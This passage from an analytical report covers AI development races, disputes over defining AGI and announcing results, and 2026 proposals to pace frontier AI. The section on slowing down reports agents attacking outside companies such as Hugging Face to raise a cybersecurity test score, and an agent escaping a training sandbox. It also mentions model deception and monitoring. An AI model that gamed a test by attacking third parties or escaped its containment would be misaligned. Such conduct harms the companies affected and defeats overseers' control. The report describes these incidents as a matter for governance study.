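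The researchers later added the 10 percent group. Its behaviour differed from that of the other two groups by about a third of a standard deviation, a small to moderate effect. The regression estimates suggest that people took more risks when the maximum was low, as one would expect, but one of the paper's captions gives the opposite direction.

The clearest result, from an unplanned analysis, is that the odds of a player choosing unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had done so in the previous round. This fits Fudenberg and Koh's account, in which each firm's restraint depends on what it expects the other to do.

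The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. When both players had chosen safe development in the previous round, a player's odds of switching to unsafe development were about a third higher for each step they were behind. This estimate was only just statistically significant, and it lost significance when the researchers left out each player's first choice. Among players who had themselves just chosen unsafe development, those ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose it again. All these estimates are correlations, and together the measured factors explained little of the variation in people's choices. The experiment also gave every pair the same competitive incentives, so it cannot show whether a smaller prize would have made people more careful. It did not include a disaster that would hurt both players.

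Hill and Stein found substantial haste in real competition among structural biologists. They compared protein structures at the 90th percentile of expected importance with those at the 10th. Those expected to be more important were 60 percent more likely to be part of a race. Teams finished them more than two months sooner, and the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. A drop of that size would move a structure of average quality to roughly the 24th percentile.

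Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with researchers in several fields, randomly varying how competitive a project seemed. Those who thought it was very competitive planned to work faster and do fewer quality checks, which strengthens the case that competition causes some of the haste. In structural biology, later teams recovered most of the lost quality by solving the same structures again, at a typical cost of $120,000 each. Redoing the work could not reverse an AI catastrophe of the kind in the models.

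The other study by Hill and Stein shows that the losing team's paper receives fewer citations and is nearly 20 percent less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. The team's later work also receives 20 percent fewer citations on average, and 34 percent fewer for scientists early in their careers.

Reputation affects how the two teams split the citations. When a well-known laboratory beats an obscure one, it gets 65 percent of the citations, but an obscure laboratory that beats a well-known one gets only 46 percent. So even if rivals agree to share credit equally, their audience may give more of it to the better-known team.

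Some journals now offer a grace period in which they will still consider a paper whose authors lost a race. This reduces the penalty for losing, but scientists tend to overestimate that penalty, so they also have to know about the change. An agreement that guaranteed the loser's share in advance could relieve some of the pressure to race even if it barely changed what the loser received.

### What a negotiated milestone would need to change

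A negotiated milestone could reduce racing pressure by narrowing the gap between first and second place. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added an agreement of this kind to the 2013 model. Under a windfall clause, firms promise in advance that whoever makes enormous profits from AI will give a share of them to good causes. The firms then behave as if there were less enmity between them:

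effective enmity = *e* × (1 − τ) ÷ (1 − τ*d*)

Here τ is the share of its profits the winner gives away, and *d* is how bad firms think it is for the money to go to those causes, from 0 (as good as keeping it) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). In the earlier example, the lead was 0.2, the enmity was 0.8 and the leader's safety was 0.25. If the winner must give away half its profits and *d* is 0.4, the effective enmity falls to 0.5 and the leader's safety rises to 0.4.

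Gan's model gives a similar result for a smaller prize. If the prize is a quarter rather than half of what the labs stand to gain, the chance of catastrophe in a race falls from 75 to 49 percent.

Both results depend on firms believing that the prize really will be smaller. Bova and colleagues find that, before anyone has won, firms would rarely want to leave the agreement after learning each other's capabilities. But they acknowledge that a winner with enough AI-generated wealth might be able to disrupt legal proceedings and break its promise. To persuade firms to join, they suggest that the clause should take effect only if every competitor signs.

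A milestone could also help by exposing hidden progress, if rivals can respond to what they learn. For example, an agreement could require firms to report when an internal model passes a test, rather than when it is released. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, this might be enough to sustain pacing. A milestone that bound every developer to the same pace would do more, but most of the benefit would come from the limit on speed.

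None of these models includes bargaining over what counts as winning. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, every team races to build the first AI, while Han and colleagues use a fixed number of steps. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) presents a later model of the same kind, in which the race ends when a team reaches a "designated objective". Bova and colleagues let firms agree on what happens to the profits, but not on what they have to build. Gan fixes both milestones in advance, and Fudenberg and Koh's race has no finish line. In the experiment, the rules decided who won, and structural biologists already agree on what it means to solve a protein's structure.

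The models therefore cannot show directly whether settling a contested finish line would make a race safer, but they do suggest two ways it could backfire. The first is that developers could learn much more about where they stand. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to the case in which nobody knows even their own capability, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. In the example with two teams and an enmity of 1, going from no information to full information raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 67 percent. If agreeing on a finish line also halved the enmity, the chance would instead fall to 42 percent.

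The other danger is choosing a finish line that is too close. If rivals attached a large prize to a milestone only a few steps away, they would create the kind of short race that spreads carelessness in Han and colleagues' model. A definition would be more useful for deciding when to slow down than for setting a finish line. The two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can adjust their pace to the safety threshold because both know where it is, but real developers would first have to agree on its location.

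## 2018 to 2026: defining AGI and announcing AI results

AI companies have had to define AGI when a promise or a payment depended on it. OpenAI defined it in its charter and again in its contract with Microsoft, but both definitions have since lost most of their effect. The companies rarely disagree about what counts as success in mathematics, but they still argue about who deserves credit and when to announce results.

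### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It was concerned that the last stage of development could become a race with no time for safety precautions, so it promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

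In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, a promise like this would help by widening the leader's lead. With an enmity of 0.8 and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.25. If the second team dropped out and the third was 0.6 behind, the leader's safety would rise to 0.75. For this to happen, the leader would have to believe the promise while still deciding how careful to be.

That would have been difficult, because the trigger depends on forecasting when a rival will build AGI, which nobody has a test for. The charter did not name anyone outside OpenAI to make the forecast or to decide whether the rival was safety-conscious, so OpenAI would have decided for itself whether it had to stop.

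OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited the promise as one of the ways the company had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome. In April 2026 OpenAI published a new set of principles without the promise, as Euronews (2026) reported. The charter was still on OpenAI's website that June, but by then OpenAI (2026) was describing its work as guided by the new principles. OpenAI has therefore stopped relying on the promise without clearly withdrawing it.

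In April 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested a different remedy for racing. He wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things", and that the solution is to share the technology widely so that nobody has the ring. This would make coming first less valuable, but it wouldn't require anyone to stop competing.

There is no public record of OpenAI or a rival invoking the promise. Feedbagel's *OpenAI's Charter Commitment to Surrender AGI Race to Safety-Focused Competitors* summarises one commentator's argument that Anthropic qualifies and that OpenAI should concede the race to it. Reuters reported that OpenAI's board approached Anthropic about a merger in November 2023, days after dismissing Altman, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, declined. The board seems to have made the approach because it was looking for someone to run OpenAI, not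 because it judged that Anthropic was close to AGI.

### The AGI clause with Microsoft

Far more money depended on the definition of AGI in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and later committed a total of about $13 billion. In return, it could use and sell OpenAI's pre-AGI technology. OpenAI's board, which then controlled the company through a non-profit, would decide when AGI had arrived.

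The clause was meant to keep an investor from controlling AGI. It also gave the two companies opposing interests in how AGI was defined, because Microsoft would keep its rights until AGI was declared, and OpenAI could end them by declaring it early.

A 2023 agreement added a second definition, based on profit. The threshold was about $100 billion, according to TechCrunch's *Microsoft and OpenAI have a financial definition of AGI* (2024), which drew on documents obtained by The Information. OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a year at the time and did not expect to make a profit until 2029.

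The figure makes more sense as protection for an investor than as a measure of intelligence, since a company could earn $100 billion from a mediocre system or sell a brilliant one at a loss. The threshold reportedly matched the total profits that OpenAI's early backers were entitled to, so Microsoft could expect to be repaid before it lost access.

Wired's *OpenAI's Unreleased AGI Paper Could Complicate Microsoft Negotiations* (2025) reports that OpenAI's board could still declare AGI on its own under the charter's definition, while Microsoft had to approve any claim to have met the profit test. OpenAI's unreleased paper set out five levels of general AI capability. Some people at OpenAI worried that publishing a graded scale would make it harder to declare AGI, though the company denied holding the paper back to protect its partnership with Microsoft.

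In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. They did not publish the panel's members or criteria, whereas the panel that judged claims to have discovered heavy elements had published its criteria before ruling on any of them. The companies also made less depend on the panel's verdict. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI. It also received a stake of about 27 percent in OpenAI's new for-profit company, worth about $135 billion, so it would profit from AGI as a shareholder too.

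OpenAI would still pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's confidential research methods when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. When Amazon invested in OpenAI in February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said that they had not changed the contractual definition of AGI or the process for determining whether it had been achieved.

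Two months later, OpenAI and Microsoft stopped tying the payments to AGI. OpenAI would share its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total, whatever progress its technology made. Microsoft's licence still ran to 2032 but was no longer exclusive.

| Terms | Who could decide that AGI had arrived | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's board | Microsoft's rights to later technology |
| 2023, as reported | OpenAI's board; Microsoft had to approve a claim under the profit test | Microsoft's rights to later technology |
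| October 2025 | OpenAI, with verification by an expert panel | The revenue share, access to research methods and exclusive rights |
| April 2026 | Nobody needed to for the revenue share or the licence | Neither the revenue share nor the length of the licence |

In 1869 the railroad companies ended a dispute by agreeing on a finish line and making the money depend on it. OpenAI and Microsoft instead stopped tying money to AGI and used dates and a cap that either company could check. This was a sensible way to end a commercial dispute, but it did not settle what AGI means.

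### Two attempts to measure AGI

Researchers without a contract to interpret have proposed more careful definitions. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind rejected a single finish line in favour of a scale. It compares an AI system's performance with that of skilled adults on a wide range of mental tasks:

- An "emerging" AGI is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person.
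- A "competent" AGI is at least as good as the median skilled adult at most tasks.
- An "expert" AGI reaches the 90th percentile.
- A "virtuoso" AGI reaches the 99th percentile.
- A "superhuman" system outperforms everyone.

Morris and colleagues put the ChatGPT of 2023 at the first level and thought no system had reached the second. Whether AGI had arrived therefore depended on which level one meant. The paper also left open which tasks to include and how to test them.

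*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is more specific. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores AI systems in ten areas based on a widely used psychological theory of human mental abilities, including mathematics, working memory and visual processing. Each area is worth 10 points out of 100. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27 percent, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57 percent.

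GPT-5 received full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing long-term memories, because it could not keep learning from experience as a person does. A system with this limitation and full marks in the other nine areas would score 90 percent, although a person who could not store long-term memories could hardly hold a job.

The total also depends on the weights. Without the category for storing memories, GPT-5's score would rise from 57 to 63 percent, and if that category counted double, the score would fall to 52 percent. Equal weights are a reasonable choice, but a company with money at stake could argue for others. GPT-5's score is a poor guide to current models, because OpenAI has since released the more capable GPT-6.

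Other researchers think AGI has already arrived. Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that existing language models meet any reasonable standard for it, because people do not have to excel at everything to count as generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues would presumably reply that a system that cannot form lasting memories lacks something basic, so the two groups could disagree about whether AGI has arrived even if they agreed on every test result.

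### The Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for school students, has a much clearer standard. Contestants write proofs for six problems, each worth 7 points. In 2025 a gold medal required 35 of the 42 points. AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five problems and scored exactly 35.

OpenAI announced its result on 19 July, within hours of the closing ceremony in Australia. Three former Olympiad medallists had graded its proofs and agreed on the marks. Google DeepMind announced its result on 21 July, after the contest's own coordinators had graded its work by the same standards they used for students. The Olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed Google DeepMind's score, but the organisers said they could not verify how much computing power the companies had used or whether people had helped.

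Accounts differ on how long the organisers had asked companies to wait. One coordinator wrote that companies were asked to wait a week after the closing ceremony, so that the students could enjoy their success first. Noam Brown of OpenAI said the company had consulted one organiser, who asked it only to wait until after the ceremony. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said his company had respected the organisers' original request and had permission to publish when it did. Harmonic, a start-up that had also entered a system, waited until 28 July.

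OpenAI could therefore say it was first, and Google DeepMind could say it had the first officially graded gold. At CERN in 2012, the two Higgs teams shared a date set by the laboratory they both depended on. The Olympiad's organisers, by contrast, could withhold only an official grade, which OpenAI did not need because it had arranged its own grading. According to Brown, the organisers had earlier invited OpenAI to take part using formal proofs, written in code that a computer can check, but OpenAI declined because it was working on proofs in ordinary language.

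By the following July the contest was too easy to separate the best systems. AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026) reports that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores. Seven of the 666 human contestants also scored perfectly, according to NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly* (2026). A gold medal, a widely recognised goal for years, stopped being a useful one about a year after AI systems reached it. The companies had meanwhile moved on to unsolved problems.

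### An offer of a joint announcement

One of those problems concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point where the fluid's speed becomes infinite under the equations. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for a solution.

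On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had found such a singularity. According to Quanta Magazine, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had announced 12 hours earlier that he and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had solved several closely related problems. They had used various AI models, including OpenAI's.

Altman said that OpenAI started its effort after hearing rumours that Anthropic's models had solved a major mathematical problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Sébastien Bubeck, who works on mathematics at OpenAI, told Scientific American (2026) that its model had developed the proof the preceding weekend. He denied using the pair's proofs or prompts. OpenAI said that it had not looked at the pair's user data but could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped to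 improve its models.

*The Fight Over OpenAI's Math Breakthrough* (Wright, 2026) reports that OpenAI also said it had offered the pair simultaneous release and a joint announcement recognising priority. As described, the offer was close to what Collins and Venter accepted in 2000. But Buckmaster says he was pressured over publication and authorship in calls with OpenAI on 6 September, including to leave out Alpöge because Alpöge worked for Anthropic, according to The Next Web. He also says he took some remarks as threats to his career. OpenAI disputes his characterisation, and no independent witness has supported either account.

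Whatever happened on those calls, the offer came from a party to the dispute, with only days left. Collins and Venter had a mediator they both trusted, Ari Patrinos, and seven weeks between their first meeting and the announcement. OpenAI did not intend to claim the $1 million, so the dispute was about credit rather than the prize money.

### One hypothesis, two refutations

The next month OpenAI and Anthropic reached the same result on the same day. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a row of on-off switches can be set to satisfy every rule on a list, when each rule mentions only three of the switches. With *n* switches there are 2^*n* settings, so each extra switch doubles the work of trying them all. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, held that for some fixed number *c* above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT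 needs at least about 2^(*cn*) steps.

Refuting the hypothesis therefore required an algorithm whose exponent eventually becomes smaller than any fixed fraction of *n*. Both companies' models found one on 16 October 2026, with a running time of roughly:

steps = 2^(*k* × *n* × log log *n* ÷ √log *n*)

Here *k* is a constant, and the fraction shrinks extremely slowly. If *k* were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, the algorithm would save nothing at 65,536 switches, and with 2^64 switches (about 18 billion billion) the exponent would still be three quarters of *n*. The algorithm has no obvious practical use, but it refutes the hypothesis because it meets the exact condition for refutation that Impagliazzo and Paturi had stated 27 years earlier.

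Both companies announced their results on 26 October. Two days later, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that OpenAI announced first and Anthropic released its paper later. He mentions no arrangement between them. Anthropic had held its result for ten days by then. It may have published when it did because OpenAI had, in which case the shared date resulted from competition rather than an agreement to share credit.

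Unlike Anthropic, which did not appoint outside reviewers, OpenAI asked Ryan Williams of MIT to organise a review. Williams brought in Impagliazzo and Paturi to help check whether their hypothesis had been disproved. The three worked without pay and signed no confidentiality agreement, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). OpenAI's first version of the paper was unreadable, and a team spent ten days rewriting it. In *Message to the TCS Community on ETH*, the reviewers told other theorists that OpenAI planned to release its documents and invited them to help study the documents.

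Each company also published its proof in Lean, a programming language whose checker confirms that every step follows from the ones before. Lean cannot check whether the theorem in the file matches the one in the paper. OpenAI's Lean file proved a slightly slower running time than its paper did, though still fast enough to refute the hypothesis. Anthropic used AI models to compare its two versions and kept the formal statement short so a person could read it.

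Volunteers soon did some of this work. One read both companies' formal statements by hand. Another, Carlos Toledo, used AI agents to check a step that both companies had left informal, the link between the theoretical machine in the Lean proofs and an ordinary computer. Other theorists looked for simpler arguments. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted theirs by 28 October, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) described another a month later. These arguments do more than a certificate would to help people understand why the hypothesis fails. When Anthropic posted *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) on Hexagon, a site for mathematical papers, the listing described the text as mainly AI-generated, with "some parts" understood by people.

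### The committee on Yang–Mills theory

On the day of the 3-SAT announcements, OpenAI also released a computer-checked proof in physics. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, the company had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" and organise groups to study the new results. The experts recommended a different release strategy for each subject.

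The physics proof concerned pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. Physicists had used the theory for decades without a proof that it was mathematically well defined in four dimensions, and OpenAI's model supplied one. In November, a committee of five outside experts accepted the proof. Their report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), also criticised OpenAI for not properly crediting the earlier human work on which the proof relies.

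Another Millennium Problem concerns Yang–Mills theory. The Clay Institute requires a proof that the theory exists and that it has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. Kagan-Kans (2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that OpenAI had proved the first part, while the second was still open in late November. Because the institute had written down both requirements in 2000, nobody had to negotiate over whether OpenAI had solved the whole problem.

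### Why a proof is easier to agree on

In these cases mathematicians had fixed the target before any AI company had an interest in it. Impagliazzo and Paturi, for example, wrote their hypothesis before the AI company involved existed, so they could not have worded it to suit that company. The people who defined AGI for OpenAI and Microsoft, by contrast, knew roughly what they would lose under each wording.

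A proof is also much easier to check than to find. A rival can run the Lean file itself and has a strong incentive to look for a mistake in the statement. Claims of general intelligence are harder to settle by testing, because people still have to decide which abilities matter and what level of performance is enough. An expert panel can decide, but a company it rules against can reasonably say that other experts would have decided differently.

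OpenAI also had less to lose by conceding, because an error in its 3-SAT proof would have embarrassed the company but ended no contract. If Microsoft and OpenAI had tied a $13 billion partnership to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, their lawyers might well have argued about whether the slower algorithm in the Lean file counted, but they would have had much less room to argue than over AGI.

The companies still raced to finish first even though results were easy to check. OpenAI tackled Navier–Stokes because it had heard a rumour about a competitor, and had a proof within days. A proof can show that a result is correct without showing whose ideas it used. Buckmaster and OpenAI disagreed about this attribution, and the Yang–Mills committee criticised it. Clear targets may even have intensified these races, because a company that reached one could be confident that everyone would recognise the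 achievement.

### The joint statement on cryptography

On 5 December 2026 the two companies jointly announced that their models had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects messages and payments. They were not publishing the results, but both had told the US government about them. The New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency had asked the companies to pause this research and to limit any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency.

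Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks. They also said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and they did not announce a pause.

The genome laboratories had agreed in Bermuda to release their data quickly, partly so that none of them could gain by keeping secrets. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, had reason to restrict access together, since either could have won attention by publishing an attack that criminals could then have used. The mathematical results were easy to accept because outside mathematicians could read the 3-SAT proofs and simplify them within days. With access to the cryptographic findings restricted, most people have to trust the companies'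 assessment of the danger.

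## July to December 2026: AI developers call for a slower pace

Anthropic and OpenAI were racing each other to mathematical results in the autumn of 2026, but both also called for AI development to slow down. Between July and December, their leaders went from asking the US government for help to proposing limits of their own, and each company held back some of its work. By early December they agreed that the industry needed limits, but not on what the limits should be or who should enforce them.

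### The employees' statement

On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,171 signatures. They asked the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the speed of automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. The signatories thought the companies could be close to automating this research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than people could understand or control them.

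Fortune (2026) described the statement as a request for the tools to slow AI development "if it ever becomes necessary". The statement did not call for an immediate slowdown, and it did not specify a milestone or who would judge whether one had been reached.

Many of the signatories had a great deal of say over how fast their companies went, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They said they were turning to the government because each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", which is a weaker claim than that nobody can slow down alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI came closer to the stronger claim when he wrote beside his signature that no individual actor was willing to stop unilaterally. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing ways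 to coordinate before the government got involved.

### OpenAI pauses some of its training

OpenAI, Gao's employer, had just paused some of its training because of a security failure rather than an agreement. A swarm of its agents had attacked outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He later said on a podcast that the industry might have to pace AI development to give society time to prepare for new capabilities.

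OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported that the company had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its security and monitoring. Reinforcement learning is the later stage of training, in which a model attempts tasks and the training process rewards good results. OpenAI's largest planned run of this kind was still on hold.

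OpenAI had a second reason for caution. On 7 August it determined that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules on dangerous capabilities. It then required the strictest security for work involving Astra and monitored every use of the model with tools. Many jobs stayed paused until they met the new standard. The monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the monitored work.

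The Critical level is a milestone with real consequences, but it binds only OpenAI, which both defined it and judges whether a model meets it. On 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had a set of shared safety standards, which outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce.

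In the same essay, Pachocki described the racing pressure on OpenAI. He wrote that the company was directing its research towards AI that improves itself because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier. He added that he did not think greatly accelerating this research was the right choice for the field as a whole.

### Amodei's three steps

Six days later, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the Hugging Face incident. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

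People had called for a pause since 2023, but Amodei thought one would have made little sense then. Models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very effectively, so researchers would have learned little from the extra time. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show problems such as deception, and he thought that even a year or two spent studying these problems could greatly reduce the risk.

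His plan had three steps, which companies and governments did not have to take strictly in order:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its employees have. The evaluators check that the company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Amodei thought some of this would need government support for legal reasons.
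- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step at once, whatever its rivals did. That step would let others verify a slowdown but would not cause one.

The second step was less definite. Amodei suggested two possible limits, either a cap on the computing power used for capabilities research or a rule blocking any model that reached a capability threshold without matching safety and security. The cap would apply all the time, while the rule would block a model only until its safeguards caught up. He said that pacing did not mean halting training. Companies would take the time they needed to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

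### The replies and the White House accord

Altman replied the same day. According to Reece's *Pacing the frontier* (2026), he agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also bring in independent evaluators with employee-like access. He therefore endorsed the general aim and the first step but did not commit OpenAI to any particular limit on speed.

The other endorsements were at least as quick. In *AI*, the technology writer Michael Parekh (2026) reports that Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft all agreed within hours, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips, disagreed. Supporting the call committed them to little, since it did not yet include a limit that anyone could break. Parekh writes that Washington then called the idea a hoax.

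The White House nevertheless produced its own agreement less than three weeks later. On 29 September, chief executives of AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which sets out four layers of safety controls and audits. Altman later described it as an agreement to establish safety standards and best practices, and Amodei said it advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

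The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. In Gan's model, it does not slow the race. But it gave the companies a shared commitment they could cite when proposing something more specific, as Altman did in November.

### A proposed measure

A limit on capability needs a way of measuring capability. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Models read text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. For each token, the model gives a probability, *p*, to the one that actually comes next. Then:

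loss = average of −ln(*p*)

perplexity = e^loss

If a model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125, its average loss is about 1.39 and its perplexity is 4. On average, it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity.

Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would individually adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Each would promise not to exceed a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models reached a particular milestone. This resembles Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which firms hold back until safety research catches up, except that real companies would first have to decide what counts as adequate monitoring.

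Pachocki also published OpenAI's own perplexity figures, although he knew they would show competitors more clearly where the company stood. Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests that such information can make a close race more dangerous. Rivals could also use it to check whether OpenAI was keeping to an agreed limit, but in November no limit had been agreed yet.

The figures also exposed a weakness in perplexity as a measure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, though OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Perplexity reflects only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Most of OpenAI's progress between the two releases came from later stages, including the training that taught models to reason step by step. A perplexity limit set slightly beyond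 GPT-4's score would therefore have allowed GPT-5.2.

Comparing different companies' models is difficult too, because companies divide text into tokens differently. If the model in the example used tokens twice as long and predicted the same text equally well overall, its loss per token would double and its perplexity would rise from 4 to 16. Measuring loss per letter would correct for this, but companies also train their models on different data and could test them on different texts.

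Mowshowitz still thought perplexity was useful, and urged Anthropic and other developers to publish their scores. Anthropic did so on 4 December, when *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presented the company's pretraining loss curve. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said he was eager to collaborate on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but thought it had drawbacks as the basis for a limit, which a complete pacing system would have to offset. The two companies had begun to negotiate in public over how to measure a milestone, though they had not agreed on one.

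### Two proposals on one day

On 30 November Amodei and OpenAI each published a plan. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for laws that would apply to companies at or near the frontier:

- **Risk assessments.** A company would assess a frontier model when it began training it or using it internally, as well as before releasing it, and would disclose serious incidents.
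- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or outside testers they license, would test the models. The government could block a release or an internal training run.
- **Embedded evaluators.** The access that Anthropic had volunteered in September would become compulsory.
- **A speed limit.** A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one.
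- **Pacing the frontier.** A model that passed a capability threshold without matching gains in safety and security could not go into training or use.

The speed limit is the most concrete of these. Suppose a company produces a much stronger model every 120 days. A 60-day wait would keep each new model out of capabilities research for half that time, and a 90-day wait for three quarters of it. The company could presumably keep using its older models, so research would continue, but each improvement would take longer to speed up the next. The limit's effect would depend heavily on what counts as "significantly more capable", since a company could avoid the wait by describing a model as a minor improvement.

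In the fifth principle, Amodei answered a question he had left open in September. He now preferred capability thresholds to a cap on computing power because they reward a company for making its models safer. A qualified agency would apply the thresholds. Parekh points out in a follow-up article that this would come close to requiring a licence to train a frontier model, because the agency could stop a training run even if there was no immediate danger. Amodei asked for a defined process to prevent arbitrary decisions.

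Hours later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for shared limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) becomes relative to people. Altman and his co-author, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, proposed that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew, and that a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. They suggested perplexity as the measure of capability and said that the first threshold should depend on whether people could still monitor what the models do.

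That is a sensible place to start. It is also urgent, because Pachocki had written in September that OpenAI was becoming less able to rely on reading its models' written reasoning to see what they were doing. But Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026) called the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits" in *People must remain in control of the future*.

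According to Lawfare, Anthropic has written that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". The table shows how well the calls for a slower pace meet a similar test.

| Document | Milestone | Who would judge | What would follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' statement, July | None | Nobody | Nothing automatic |
| Amodei, September | A choice of two possible limits | Outside evaluators would check safety work | Slower progress while safety work catches up |
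| White House accord, September | None for speed or capability | Auditors, for the safety controls | No penalty |
| Pachocki, November | Perplexity limits, not yet set | Each company | No going past a limit until monitoring is good enough |
| Amodei, November: speed limit | A significantly more capable model | Government, under a new law | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days |
| Amodei, November: thresholds | Dangerous capability without matching safeguards | A qualified agency | A block on training or use |
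| OpenAI, November | Capability thresholds, not yet set | Nobody named | Proof of safeguards before going further |

The railroad companies and the genome teams agreed on when they could stop racing, whereas these capability thresholds are points that a company may not pass until it has met a condition. In that respect they resemble the FDA's requirement for two months of follow-up. Only Amodei's November plan includes a regulator comparable to the FDA, and the plan needs a new law.

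### Has anyone slowed down?

Both companies have slowed some of their work. After its two-week pause in the summer, OpenAI paused again in September. It stopped training and testing its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, an environment meant to contain it. OpenAI said this pause came "at a real competitive cost".

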